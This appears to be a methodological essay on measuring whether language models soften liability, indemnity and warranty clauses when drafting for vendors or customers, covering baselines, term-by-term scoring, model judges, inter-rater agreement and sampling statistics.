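The best baseline for testing whether a model softens business contracts is usually the market norm for similar deals as of a stated date, with a scale fine enough to distinguish the terms the client might ask for. This norm falls between the two sides' positions, so a draft can depart from it toward either side. If no one has published figures for a term, as is often the case with detailed indemnity wording, a neutral form can serve as the baseline once lawyers from both sides have checked it.

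Comparing a draft with the legal default shows what a party gives up by signing instead of leaving the point open. This baseline suits a warning to a customer about a vendor's form. Consumer law is the right baseline for terms offered to the public, where it can show that a milder clause was legally necessary. A draft the model writes without being told which side it represents is useful for checking whether the model responds to the client's identity at all.

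The hardest question is whether a model favors vendors no matter who is asking, because the answer depends entirely on the baseline. This question justifies the cost of a panel. If a panel isn't possible, the tester should score the drafts against both a market norm and a neutral form, and claim a lean only if it appears against both. Whatever the baseline, the tester should write it down before reading any of the model's drafts. Many baselines are defensible, so someone who chooses afterward can make the same drafts look generous, balanced or harsh.

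## Scoring how far a clause favors one side

After choosing a baseline, a tester scores a draft by reading it one term at a time and asking who is better off than under the baseline. The worked examples below use invented drafts and figures. The evidence on how reliably people and models make these judgments comes from economists' studies of union contracts and from ACORD, the clause dataset that Wang and colleagues published in 2025.

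### The procedure

1. Split the clause into separate terms. Two points are separate terms if a negotiator could change one and leave the other alone.
2. Compare each term with the baseline. Score it +1 if it is better for the vendor, −1 if it is better for the customer, and 0 if neither party gains.
3. Copy out the wording that justifies each score.
4. Add up the scores.
5. Keep the list of term scores beside the total.

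With eight terms, the total can run from −8 to +8. Marotta-Wurgler's index of software licenses has the same structure with the sign reversed.

Splitting a clause into terms leaves the scorer the most freedom, so the tester should list the terms before reading any draft and use the same list for every draft. Otherwise a longer draft gets more terms and a bigger total. If a draft leaves out a listed term, the scorer notes the omission and scores whatever the law would supply. For example, a draft with no warranty disclaimer leaves the vendor bound by the implied warranties, so it would score −1 against a baseline that disclaims them.

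Copying out the wording behind a score lets a second reader check it. It also exposes scores based on tone, because a scorer who can't point to any words has probably reacted to how firm the draft sounds.

A model can split a clause into its terms, but someone has to check for terms it missed. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on extracting clauses on 41 subjects from 102 commercial contracts. The best model had an F1 score of 0.644 out of 1, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the real clauses it found. The marking was strict, because an answer counted only if it covered the whole passage that experts had marked, and models have improved since mid-2025. But a missed carve-out would still badly distort a favorability score, because the scorer would credit the vendor with a cap that has no exceptions.

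### Eight terms of a vendor's draft

In a hypothetical example, a software vendor charges a customer $5,000 a month and asks for liability and indemnity terms that favor it as strongly as a business customer is likely to accept. A lawyer writes one draft and a model writes another. The baseline is a neutral form that leaves the liability cap blank, filled in with the most common amount, twelve months' fees.

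| Term | Baseline | Lawyer's draft | Score | Model's draft | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap amount | Twelve months' fees | Three months' fees | +1 | Six months' fees | +1 |
| Who is capped | Both parties | Vendor only | +1 | Both parties | 0 |
| Excluded damages | Indirect losses | Indirect losses, lost data and the cost of a replacement service | +1 | Same as the lawyer's | +1 |
| Carve-outs | Confidentiality, indemnities, fraud and willful misconduct | Only what the law does not allow a contract to limit | +1 | Same as the baseline | 0 |
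| Vendor's indemnity | Infringement claims, with the usual exceptions | Same as the baseline | 0 | Same as the baseline | 0 |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over data the customer supplies | Claims over its data, its use of the software and its breaches | +1 | Same as the baseline | 0 |
| Control of the defense | Whoever pays for the defense controls it | Vendor controls every defense, including those the customer pays for | +1 | Same as the lawyer's | +1 |
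| Warranty disclaimer | All warranties except that the software works as its manual describes | Same as the baseline | 0 | Same as the baseline | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | | **+6** | | **+3** |

The softening gap is the difference in favorability between a reference draft and the model's draft, when both answer the same instruction. Here it is 6 − 3 = 3 points. Three unrequested concessions account for it:

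- The cap protects the customer as well as the vendor.
- The cap and the exclusion of damages no longer apply to breaches of confidentiality or to the indemnities.
- The customer no longer indemnifies the vendor against claims that arise from its use of the software or its breaches.

The list is more useful to the vendor than the total, because it shows which three terms to change back.

The scores also don't show a fourth difference, because the lawyer's cap of three months' fees and the model's cap of six months' fees both score +1. To record it, the tester needs a finer scale for the cap or a separate column for the dollar amount.

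Customers expect an infringement indemnity and one basic warranty, and the vendor asked for terms that a customer would accept, so the lawyer's two zeros are not softening. A lawyer who had refused both would have scored +8, and the gap between that score and the same model draft's would have been five points. The gap therefore depends on the lawyer's judgment as much as on the model's draft.

The gap also depends on how the tester split the clause. If the tester had listed confidentiality and the indemnities as separate terms instead of one entry for carve-outs, the gap between the same two drafts would be four points.

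### When one term matters more than the rest

Adding up the scores treats every term as equally important, which is often wrong. Suppose the vendor leaks customer data that the contract treats as confidential, and the customer loses $900,000. The vendor would pay $15,000 under the lawyer's draft but the full $900,000 under the model's draft, which exempts breaches of confidentiality from both the cap and the exclusion of damages. This concession moved the total by one point, the same as extending the cap to a customer who may never owe the vendor more than its fees.

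A total score can hide the problem completely. Imagine a third draft that scores +1 on seven terms but −1 on its carve-out for "any breach of this Agreement". Its total is +6, the same as the lawyer's, but the carve-out removes most of the protection the low cap gives the vendor. Adding the scores still counts that cap as an advantage because it ignores how the terms interact. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) avoids a similar problem by grading each clause by its worst defect instead of its average.

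### Weighting terms by money

One remedy is to replace points with dollars. The tester lists the events that could trigger each term, estimates how likely each one is, and works out what the vendor would lose under each draft. The expected difference is the probability multiplied by the difference in loss. The probabilities here are invented:

| Event | Chance in a year | Vendor's loss, lawyer's draft | Vendor's loss, model's draft | Expected difference |
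|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor leaks data and the customer loses $900,000 | 2% | $15,000 | $900,000 | $17,700 |
| Outage causes $100,000 of direct loss | 10% | $15,000 | $30,000 | $1,500 |
| Outsider's claim over the customer's use of the software costs $200,000 | 1% | $0 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Customer exceeds its license and the vendor loses $300,000 | 0.5% | $0 | $270,000 | $1,350 |
| **Total** | | | | **$22,550** |

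The data leak now accounts for 78% of the difference between the drafts, although the carve-outs contributed only one of the three points. The outage row reflects the more generous cap amount, which the scores did not capture.

But the result depends heavily on guesses. If the chance of a leak is 0.2% instead of 2%, the total falls to $6,620 and the leak's share to 27%. Few vendors know which figure is closer. Terms such as control of the defense are also hard to price, because what they allocate is the decision about when to settle. A tester can reasonably use dollars for the few terms on which two drafts differ, and should publish the assumed probabilities so that readers can substitute their own.

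### Counting duties and rights

Lawyers can't score tens of thousands of contracts term by term, so researchers with large collections count features of the text instead. In *The Language of Contract*, Ash, MacLeod and Naidu (2019) counted duties and entitlements in about 30,000 Canadian union agreements from 1986 to 2015. They used software to analyze the grammar of each sentence and identify who had to do something and who was entitled to something. "The employer shall provide" is a duty of the firm, while "employees shall receive" is an entitlement of the workers.

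They found about as many duties on employers as on workers, but almost all the entitlements belonged to the workers. Counting only duties would have made the agreements look balanced.

*Do Words Matter?* (Arold, Ash and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same project, sorted 3.2 million statements by party and type. Workers' rights made up 22.9% of them and firms' rights 0.9%. A Canadian employer may manage the workplace as it likes except where the agreement limits it, so it has little need for written rights, and the difference doesn't mean that the agreements gave workers most of the power. Like a favorability score, the count has to be interpreted in light of what the law provides when a contract doesn't address an issue.

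A raw count of workers' rights would also partly measure the size of the employer, because these agreements have about 9% more clauses when the workforce is twice as large. Arold and colleagues therefore used workers' rights as a share of all clauses.

That share seems to reflect how much a contract favors workers. Among 125 manufacturers that had also answered a management survey, it was higher at firms whose practices were more favorable to workers. It also fell sharply in Chrysler's 2005 contract with the Canadian Auto Workers, in which the union made large concessions. In *Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining* (2025), the same economists estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in workers' rights is worth about 5.7% of wages. They inferred this from how rights and wages changed when income tax rates changed.

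Counting works much less well on a single commercial clause. Take this invented sentence:

> Customer shall receive a credit of 5% of the monthly fee as its only remedy for an outage.

Under Arold and colleagues' rules, "shall receive" marks a right, so the sentence counts in the customer's favor. But it takes away the customer's right to claim damages for the outage, which the law would otherwise allow. A conditional right in a union agreement usually does benefit the workers, because they would not otherwise have it.

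A count of each party's duties can also reflect the length of the text rather than which side it favors. If a vendor's drafter splits one broad indemnity into three sentences, the customer appears to have three duties instead of one, though the customer owes exactly the same. Eight sentences about how the vendor will send notices look like eight burdens on the vendor. The sentence "Vendor's total liability will not exceed three months' fees" could be worth more to the vendor than everything else in the section, but it may not be counted at all because its grammatical subject is "liability" and not one of the parties.

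### Comparing drafts in pairs

Lawyers often find it easier to choose between two clauses than to grade one. Arold and colleagues report that even labor lawyers hesitate to label most clauses in isolation. They give the example of a clause that lets a company hire temporary staff for short projects if the union agrees. It is hard to label this clause as good or bad for workers, but it is clearly less beneficial to them than a clause that provides retired employees with life insurance.

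The drawback of comparing clauses in pairs is the number of judgments it takes. Arold and colleagues had 16 types of clause. Labeling 100 clauses of each type would have taken 1,600 judgments, but making 100 comparisons for every pairing of types took 24,000, so they used a model to make them. A softening test is much smaller. Ten drafts written to the same instruction make 45 pairs, which a lawyer can read in a day or two if the clauses are short.

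Comparing drafts in pairs ranks them but doesn't show how far apart they are or which of them favor the vendor. To find which favor the vendor, the tester can include the baseline text among the drafts and set its score to zero, so that every draft that beats it falls on the vendor's side. To measure distances, the tester can use the share of lawyers who prefer one draft to another. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into a scale, the distance between two drafts is the natural logarithm of the odds of preferring one to the other. If three lawyers in four choose the first draft, the odds are 3 to 1 and the distance is about 1.1.

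A question comparing two drafts has to name a side, as in "Which draft would you rather sign as the vendor?" instead of "Which draft is better?" For *What to Read in a Contract?* (2022), annotators with legal knowledge compared sentences from leases and chose the more important one for a given party. Prohibitions ranked highest for tenants and entitlements for landlords. The annotators judged importance rather than advantage, but the difference between the parties is a reason to name a side when asking about advantage too.

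Pairwise comparison can detect the effect of a decisive term that a total score misses. A lawyer choosing for the vendor would almost certainly prefer the original +6 draft to the one with a carve-out for any breach. But the choice alone doesn't show the reason, and a lawyer may prefer a draft simply because it reads better. Pairwise comparison is therefore best used to check the term scores. If lawyers repeatedly prefer the draft with the lower total, either the list of terms or the equal weighting is wrong.

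### Blind scoring and agreement

Scorers shouldn't know who wrote a draft or what instruction the writer received. They may look harder for concessions if they know a model wrote the draft, or read an ambiguous sentence as strong if they know the vendor asked for strong terms. The tester should remove titles such as "Vendor-Favorable Terms", put every draft in the same format, and shuffle them. Scorers still need the baseline and a description of the deal. Afterward, another person compares their scores with the instruction to decide which terms count as unrequested concessions.

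At least two people should score the same drafts separately. The percentage of terms on which they agree is easy to calculate, but it can be misleading because two scorers who were guessing would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

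Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here two invented lawyers have each scored ten drafts with eight terms, or 80 terms in all:

| | Lawyer B: −1 | Lawyer B: 0 | Lawyer B: +1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer A: −1** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| **Lawyer A: 0** | 3 | 17 | 4 | 24 |
| **Lawyer A: +1** | 1 | 4 | 43 | 48 |
| **Total** | 8 | 24 | 48 | 80 |

The lawyers agreed on 4 + 17 + 43 = 64 terms, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.80. Each lawyer scored 10% of the terms as −1, 30% as 0 and 60% as +1. If they had scored at random in those proportions, their expected agreement would have been 0.10² + 0.30² + 0.60² = 0.46. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63.

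The lawyers picked opposite sides in only two of the 16 disagreements. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when scores are close, is 0.66 if a disagreement between −1 and +1 counts twice as much as one between neighboring scores.

Kappa is most revealing when nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose two lawyers each give +1 to 76 of the 80 terms and 0 to the other four, but choose different terms for the zeros. They agree on 90% of the terms, but would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. The lawyers agree that vendor drafts favor vendors but not on which terms are exceptions, and those exceptions are what a softening test is meant to find. Including drafts written for customers gives the scorers a wider range of terms to tell apart.

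Whether a kappa of 0.63 is good enough depends on the size of the effect. The two lawyers differ on 1.6 terms per draft, which is a lot when the softening gap is three points. Some of those differences cancel out in the total, and averaging over many drafts reduces the rest. A claim about a single draft is less reliable, so the lawyers should discuss the terms they disagree on and record both the original and the agreed scores.

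### What ACORD offers

Using a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output against a rubric) can save money, but the tester has to check the judge against clauses that experts have already labeled. ACORD is one of the few public sources with labels for buyer-favorable and seller-favorable clauses.

Wang and colleagues built their dataset from about 400 commercial contracts filed with the US securities regulator and 50 sets of online terms from large companies. Lawyers wrote 114 search queries of the kind they use when looking for wording to adapt. For each query, trained students looked for about ten relevant clauses and twenty that were related but did not answer the query. Two experienced attorneys and a student then rated each clause from one to five stars. If the ratings were more than two stars apart, or the raters disagreed about relevance, a panel of three to six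 attorneys reviewed them. The final score is the average of the three ratings.

The dataset contains more than 126,000 pairs of a query and a clause. Experts rated roughly 3,500 of these, and the team automatically added about 123,000 one-star pairs from unrelated categories. Wang and colleagues estimate that the work would have cost over $1 million at normal hourly rates.

Eight of the queries are for seller-favorable and buyer-favorable versions of four kinds of clause: liability caps, warranty disclaimers, waivers of indirect damages, and indemnities. The first three kinds cover five of the eight terms in the worked example, and the indemnity queries relate to the other three.

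The stars measure how well a clause answers the query, not how far it favors the seller. A clause that is relevant but flawed gets three stars, and one of the listed flaws is being "too one-sided and unfair". An extreme liability cap could therefore get fewer stars than a moderate one, even when the query asked for a seller-favorable cap. A tester who treated the stars as a favorability score would penalize one-sided clauses that some clients ask for.

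Wang and colleagues used the dataset to test search systems. The best one used a small model to retrieve clauses and GPT-4o to score them. It reached 79.1% on a measure of ranking quality where 100% means the best possible order. It was much worse at putting the best clauses in the top five places, scoring 62.1% for clauses rated four stars or more and 17.2% for five-star clauses. The published results are broken down by clause type but not by favorability, so they don't show whether any system could distinguish clauses that favor the seller from clauses that favor the buyer.

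Some of the detailed results are still useful for designing a judge. One system that used a small, older ranking model scored zero on "unilateral liability cap", although people found such clauses easily. That query depends on whether the cap protects one party or both, which was one of the three concessions in the worked example. GPT-4o did very badly on the query "as-is clause" but got a perfect score after a lawyer lengthened it to ask for a clause "that disclaims all warranties". A judge's instructions should therefore describe each term in full, not just name it. Longer wording doesn't always help, though, as GPT-4o did worse on the medium-length version of a query about changes of control than on the short one.

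On the same measure, GPT-4o also ranked clauses much better when it scored them one at a time (76.9%) than when it compared them in pairs (58.0%). Arold and colleagues had expected people to find pairs easier, but that may not hold for a model, so the tester should try both methods.

The experts disagreed substantially on 21% of the ratings before the panel intervened. That rate isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with a kappa.

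### Checking a model judge

Arold and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a question close to favorability by asking it which of two sentences from a union agreement was more likely to be a benefit for workers. It agreed with human labels on 62.7% of 102 pairs, and on 83.3% when one of the sentences was a workers' right. Current models are far more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well a judge would do today. But the gap between them shows that a judge can do well on obvious cases and much worse on the rest. Softening usually produces subtle cases, because the two drafts answer the same instruction and differ in a few phrases.

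To validate a judge with ACORD, a tester could take the clauses rated four or five stars for a seller-favorable query, pair each with a clause rated as highly for the matching buyer-favorable query, and ask the judge which one a seller would prefer. This tests the basic ability to tell which side a clause favors. It will be too easy to show whether the judge can detect a single added carve-out. Because the dataset is public, a recent model may also have seen it in training.

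So the tester also needs a set of test clauses labeled by lawyers who represent each side. The scores should rank otherwise identical liability caps of three, six, twelve and twenty-four months' fees in that order. Swapping the words "Vendor" and "Customer" throughout a clause and its baseline should reverse the sign of the score. Adding a paragraph of harmless procedure shouldn't change the score. A judge that fails any of these checks is measuring something other than who gains from the clause.

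### Judges that prefer balanced text

The most dangerous error is for the judge to treat a balanced draft as a better one. In an extreme case, the judge might start each draft at 8 and deduct one point for every point of advantage to the vendor. The lawyer's draft, at +6, would get a quality grade of 2, and the model's softened draft, at +3, would get a 5. A tester who subtracts the model's grade from the lawyer's would get −3, miss the softening, and wrongly conclude that the model served the vendor better than the lawyer did.

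The same judge can also show softening where there is none. Suppose another model favors the vendor too heavily and writes a draft that should score +8. The judge gives it 0, two points below the lawyer's draft, so the tester reports a softening gap of two points. But the model conceded less than the lawyer did, and the vendor's problem is that the customer may refuse to sign.

Real rubrics contain milder versions of this preference. *RCBSF* (2026), a system that revises contracts automatically, uses three grades to rate the allocation of rights by risk. The best grade describes rights as "balanced", with joint consent for major matters. A clause that gives the client sole control can't get a better grade, so the grade wouldn't show the change from a strong draft to a balanced one.

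Narayanan and Singh criticize a clause for capping a provider's liability at the fees paid without carve-outs for confidentiality, fraud or infringement, and they praise the best model in their study for "clearer liability balancing". These comments make sense for a clause meant for both parties to sign. But if a vendor had asked for the strongest cap available, the confidentiality and infringement carve-outs would be concessions, and a judge that followed the comments would reward the model for including them.

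With the safest instruction, the judge sees one term and the baseline wording, decides which party is better off than under the baseline, and supports the answer with a quotation. The instruction avoids words like "good", "fair" and "reasonable". Whether the term is enforceable or likely to be accepted goes in a separate column, because those questions matter to the client but are different from which party the term favors.

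Even then, the tester should look at the direction of the judge's mistakes as well as their number. Suppose a judge never misreads a 0 but scores a fifth of the +1 terms as 0. On average it would give the lawyer's draft 4.8 instead of 6 and the model's draft 2.4 instead of 3, so the gap would shrink from 3 points to 2.4. Judging more drafts would not fix this, because every error lowers the score. If the judge erred equally often in both directions, the errors would average out over many drafts.

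## Running a controlled test of softening

A single pair of drafts, one by a model and one by a lawyer, can show only that the model conceded more on that occasion. To find out whether it would do the same in another deal, or write an equally mild draft for the other party, a tester has to request the same clauses for both sides of the same deal, many times, and give lawyers the same requests.

### The requests

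The test starts with one set of deal facts, worded so that neither party seems to have written them. For example, a vendor will supply inventory software to a retailer for $5,000 a month and will hold the retailer's customer data. New York law governs, and neither party has proposed any wording yet. The facts need to include the governing law because the meaning of "as favorable as the law allows" depends on it.

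The requests then differ only in the client and the strength of the instruction:

| Strength | Request for the vendor | Request for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Side named only | "We are the vendor. Draft the liability clause." | "We are the customer. Draft the liability clause." |
| Favorable | The same, plus "Make it favorable to us." | The same, plus "Make it favorable to us." |
| Maximum | The same, plus "Make it as favorable to us as the law allows." | The same, plus "Make it as favorable to us as the law allows." |

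A seventh request names no side for the draft to favor, so it has only one strength. Each deal has 21 prompts, seven for each of three clause types (liability, indemnity and warranty). These types together cover the eight terms scored earlier.

Giving the instruction at three strengths shows whether a model responds to emphasis. Suppose the lawyers' vendor drafts rise from +4 to +6 to +8 as the instruction gets stronger. A model that scores +1, +3 and +5 is three points milder every time, but its users can get a firmer draft by asking for one. If the model scores +3 at every strength, a stronger instruction makes no difference.

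Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, varied the strength of their requests in a similar way, asking models to make a text "slightly" or "much" more formal, longer or harder to read. They measured two kinds of error separately: changing the requested quality by the wrong amount, and changing something the request didn't mention. The second kind was common even in the strongest models they tested. In a contract, a model might add an arbitration clause along with the stronger indemnity the vendor wanted, so scorers should note changes outside the listed terms.

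### Running the model

The tester sends each request in a new conversation with memory, web search and uploaded files switched off. Otherwise, information about the client's identity from an earlier exchange may affect the draft, and the no-side request would no longer be neutral. The tester collects several drafts per prompt, say five, because the same prompt can produce a one-sided clause on one run and a mutual clause on the next.

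The record should include the exact model version, the date, the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message), the settings and how the model was accessed, such as through a chat app or a developer interface. The language of the prompt also matters. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) translated 18 moral dilemmas into English and ran eight models again, and between two and six of each model's choices flipped.

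Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's output varies from run to run. Lowering it makes the results look more consistent, but it also changes the behavior under test, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it for the sake of consistency. The tester should use the same temperature as the users.

### The lawyers

The lawyers receive the same facts as the model, in the same words, and can't call the client. If a lawyer or the model asks a question instead of drafting, both get the same prepared answer. At least two lawyers should respond to each drafting request, so that one person's habits don't become the standard. No lawyer should write for both sides of the same deal, because the first draft would influence the second. Each can act for the vendor in half the deals and for the customer in the other half.

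Lawyers' time limits the size of the test. Ten deals produce 210 prompts, or 1,050 model drafts at five per prompt. A model judge can score that many drafts once the tester has checked the judge, but lawyers can't reasonably write that many. If lawyers answer only the "favorable" requests, they write 60 clauses, or 120 with two lawyers per request. The tester can then compare the model with lawyers at that strength, but can compare the model only with itself at the other two strengths.

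### Softening gap, steering range and side lean

Three measures come from the average total scores. Positive scores favor the vendor, as before.

- **Steering range** = vendor score − customer score. It shows how far a drafter moves when the client changes.
- **Side lean** = (vendor score + customer score) / 2. It shows whether the drafter favors one party whoever is asking.
- **Softening gap** = lawyers' score − model's score for vendor drafts, and model's score − lawyers' score for customer drafts. The order reverses because a lower score is better for the customer.

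Suppose the "favorable" requests produce these averages:

| | Lawyers | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor drafts | +6 | +3 | Softening gap of 3 |
| Customer drafts | −6 | −5 | Softening gap of 1 |
| Steering range | 12 | 8 | 4 points of range lost |
| Side lean | 0 | −1 | 1 point toward the customer |

The model softens for both clients, but three times as much for the vendor. The other two measures explain the difference. A drafter's vendor score always equals its lean plus half its range, and its customer score equals its lean minus half its range. Subtracting the model's scores from the lawyers' gives:

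Vendor gap = half the lost range + the shift in lean = 2 + 1 = 3

Customer gap = half the lost range − the shift in lean = 2 − 1 = 1

The shift in lean is the lawyers' lean minus the model's, or 0 − (−1) = 1. So the model's drafts are two points too mild for everyone, and their one-point lean toward customers makes them worse for the vendor and better for the customer.

A tester who requested only vendor drafts would see the gap of 3 and have no way to divide it. Three very different models could produce it:

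| Model's vendor score | Model's customer score | Half the lost range | Shift in lean | Vendor gap | Customer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| +3 | −5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| +3 | −8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −2 |

The first model writes soft drafts for both sides and favors neither. The third moves almost as far as the lawyers do on average but strongly favors customers, and its customer drafts go two points further than the lawyers' do. Vendors would complain that all three models' drafts are too soft. If a developer responded by training the third model to write more aggressively for every client, its customer drafts would overreach even more.

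Comparing the model's lean with the lawyers' also makes the result depend less on the baseline, because changing the zero point moves both leans equally if the scale is fine enough to register the change. But the lawyers may lean too, in which case the comparison shows only whether the model is more or less partial than they are.

### What the no-side draft adds

A lean of −1 can arise in different ways. The model may write mildly customer-favorable clauses by default and then move equally far for either client. Or its default may be balanced, and it may respond more strongly to customers than to vendors. The no-side draft distinguishes the two:

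| No-side score | Move for the vendor | Move for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 0 | 3 points | 5 points |
| +1 | 2 points | 6 points |

In the last row, the default draft slightly favors the vendor, but the model still leans toward the customer. A tester who looked only at the default draft would get the direction of the lean wrong.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, drew the same distinction for personality traits. They measured how a model answered without steering, then how far a list of principles in the system prompt could move it toward or away from a trait such as agreeableness. Many models of that time were skewed before any steering and moved further in one direction than the other.

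A model's default bias may be a poor guide to how it responds when pushed in either direction. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) pushed models in opposite directions on moral choices under 1,498 conditions. The models' bias without any push accounted for only about 16% of the variation in how unequally they responded to the two directions. Moral dilemmas are very different from indemnities, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's treatment of vendors and customers from its default clause.

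### How many drafts are enough

Suppose 20 of a model's 50 vendor drafts contain an unrequested mutual clause. The observed rate is 40%, but another 50 drafts would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show that uncertainty. For an observed proportion p from n independent drafts, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.4 and n = 50, it runs from about 28% to 54%.

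The formula assumes that the drafts are independent. They aren't if the 50 came from ten prompts with five samples each, because drafts from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. In the extreme case, every prompt produces either five mutual clauses or none. The sample is then effectively ten prompts, four of which produced mutual clauses, and the interval widens to 17–69%.

In most tests, drafts from the same prompt are partly correlated. Dividing the number of drafts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives roughly the equivalent number of independent drafts, where m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between drafts from the same prompt. With five samples per prompt and a correlation of one-third, 50 drafts are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and the interval is 22% to 61%. Ignoring the correlation can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test in which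 groups of questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Collecting more samples from the same prompts doesn't solve the problem. A thousand drafts from one prompt would give a very precise rate for that prompt, but the next user will bring another deal and describe it in other words. Miller therefore treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For n prompts with K samples each, the variance of the average score is

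(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Drawing more samples per prompt (K) reduces only the second part of the variance, which comes from differences between drafts of the same prompt, while adding prompts (n) reduces both parts. In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Taking two samples per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under the same assumptions, 50 prompts sampled once give less than half the variance of 10 prompts sampled five times, though both produce 50 drafts.

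A reworded prompt isn't fully independent of the original. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. The 21 prompts about one software deal likewise share its facts, so it is safest to resample whole deals. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library designed for repeated samples and paired comparisons of this kind.

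To calculate each gap, the tester subtracts the model's score from the lawyers' score for each deal, then averages the differences across deals. Miller recommends pairing scores this way because it removes variation that affects both drafters, such as how much room a deal leaves for a vendor-favorable cap. Suppose the vendor gap averages 3 points over ten deals, with a standard deviation of 2. The 95% interval is about 1.6 to 4.4, which excludes zero, so the tester can conclude that the model softens drafts for vendors. With the same spread, the customer gap of 1 has an interval of −0.4 to 2.4, which includes zero. If the average and spread stayed the same over forty deals, that interval would narrow to about 0.4 to 1.6.

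An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the model treats customers as well as the lawyers do. To claim that, the tester needs to decide beforehand the largest gap that would be too small to matter, say one point, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* combines such limits with a null test, which compares two sets of output from the same model. In a softening test, the gap between the two sets should be close to zero. If it isn't, the sample is too small or something changed between the runs.

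### What can go wrong

The instructions may be ambiguous. "Favorable" could mean an aggressive opening position or a clause that the other side will sign this week, and lawyers will disagree about which. If their drafts for one request range from +2 to +7, a model's draft at +3 is milder than their average but still within the range of professional opinion. The tester should report that range and repeat part of the test with different wording. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested whether an asymmetry in six models' moral decisions depended on the wording of one question. With three alternative wordings, the asymmetry appeared in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording. If a softening gap appears with only one wording, the claim should be limited to that wording.

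A hidden system prompt can also cause a concession. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that companies routinely add system prompts to their products, and that secret ones may conflict with what the user wants. If a contract tool's hidden instructions call for balanced terms, a vendor who asks for a favorable clause will get a softened draft even if the model would otherwise have complied. Testing only through the contract tool can't separate this effect from the model's own habits. Since the effect won't appear when a tester reaches the model through a developer interface, results from the two routes should be kept separate.

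A template that favors one side can bias the test. If the model starts both drafts from a vendor's form, the vendor's draft needs few changes and the customer's needs many. Every change the model misses leaves the result more favorable to the vendor, which would look like the model itself favors vendors. The tester can control for this by supplying no template, or by running the test once with a vendor's form and once with a customer's.

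Some differences between the two sides are legitimate, because a vendor and a customer have different obligations. The lawyers' drafts help to show how much those obligations matter. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (2026) warns that an unequal response to a matched pair may be a reaction to a label, a response to a relevant distinction or an artifact of the scoring. To check for a reaction to the labels, the tester can replace "vendor" and "customer" with invented company names and describe what each company does.

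Missing drafts can bias the averages. Narayanan and Singh excluded cases where Qwen 3.5 Flash failed to produce a clause. That is harmless if the failures are random, but if a model refuses mainly the most aggressive requests, excluding the refusals removes the cases where the client got least. The tester should count refusals separately and publish the number beside the scores.

The last danger is choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Three clause types, three strengths and two sides give 18 softening gaps. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 60% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. A tester who can also switch baselines has even more chances to find a false one. Before collecting any drafts, the tester should fix the terms, the baseline, the rule for missing drafts and the one or two gaps that will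 decide the question.

### The nearest published experiments

No published experiment on contract drafting appears to combine drafts requested for each side and for neither, repeated samples, and lawyers given the same instructions. Paired designs have been used for other purposes. Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" method tests whether a model treats opposing political positions evenly, and researchers built 3,240 new pairs in its categories for *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models write arguments for both sides of 15 appeals that had divided the judges. They measured whether other models found the arguments persuasive, not how much each argument claimed for its side.

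The closest test that used contracts is a small one, *Adversarial Negotiation Dynamics in Generative Language Models* (Kolbeinsson and Kolbeinsson, 2025). It paired eight small open models as buyer and seller of 100 machines. The seller's model wrote a short contract without being told to favor anyone. The buyer's model then improved it for the buyer, and the seller's model improved it for the seller. The six models not involved voted on which party the final contract favored, and sellers won by 163 verdicts to 117.

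This result can't show a lean toward sellers. Making the last changes would be an obvious advantage, and the accounts of who made them conflict. It was the seller according to the description of the method, but the buyer according to the discussion of limitations. Each pairing ran only once, no lawyer checked the verdicts, and several verdicts on one contract aren't independent. The judges also had to choose a winner without a neutral baseline, so a slight advantage counted as much as a large one.

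Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer came closer to the full design in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), but they tested summaries of court judgments. They used 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in private law and half in criminal law. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 each summarized every private-law case four times: as the plaintiff's lawyer, as the respondent's lawyer, as a judge and with no role. Language models then listed the facts and legal reasons in the original decision, labeled each as favorable or unfavorable to the plaintiff, and checked which ones appeared in each summary. The favorability score was the share of favorable points included minus the share of unfavorable points included.

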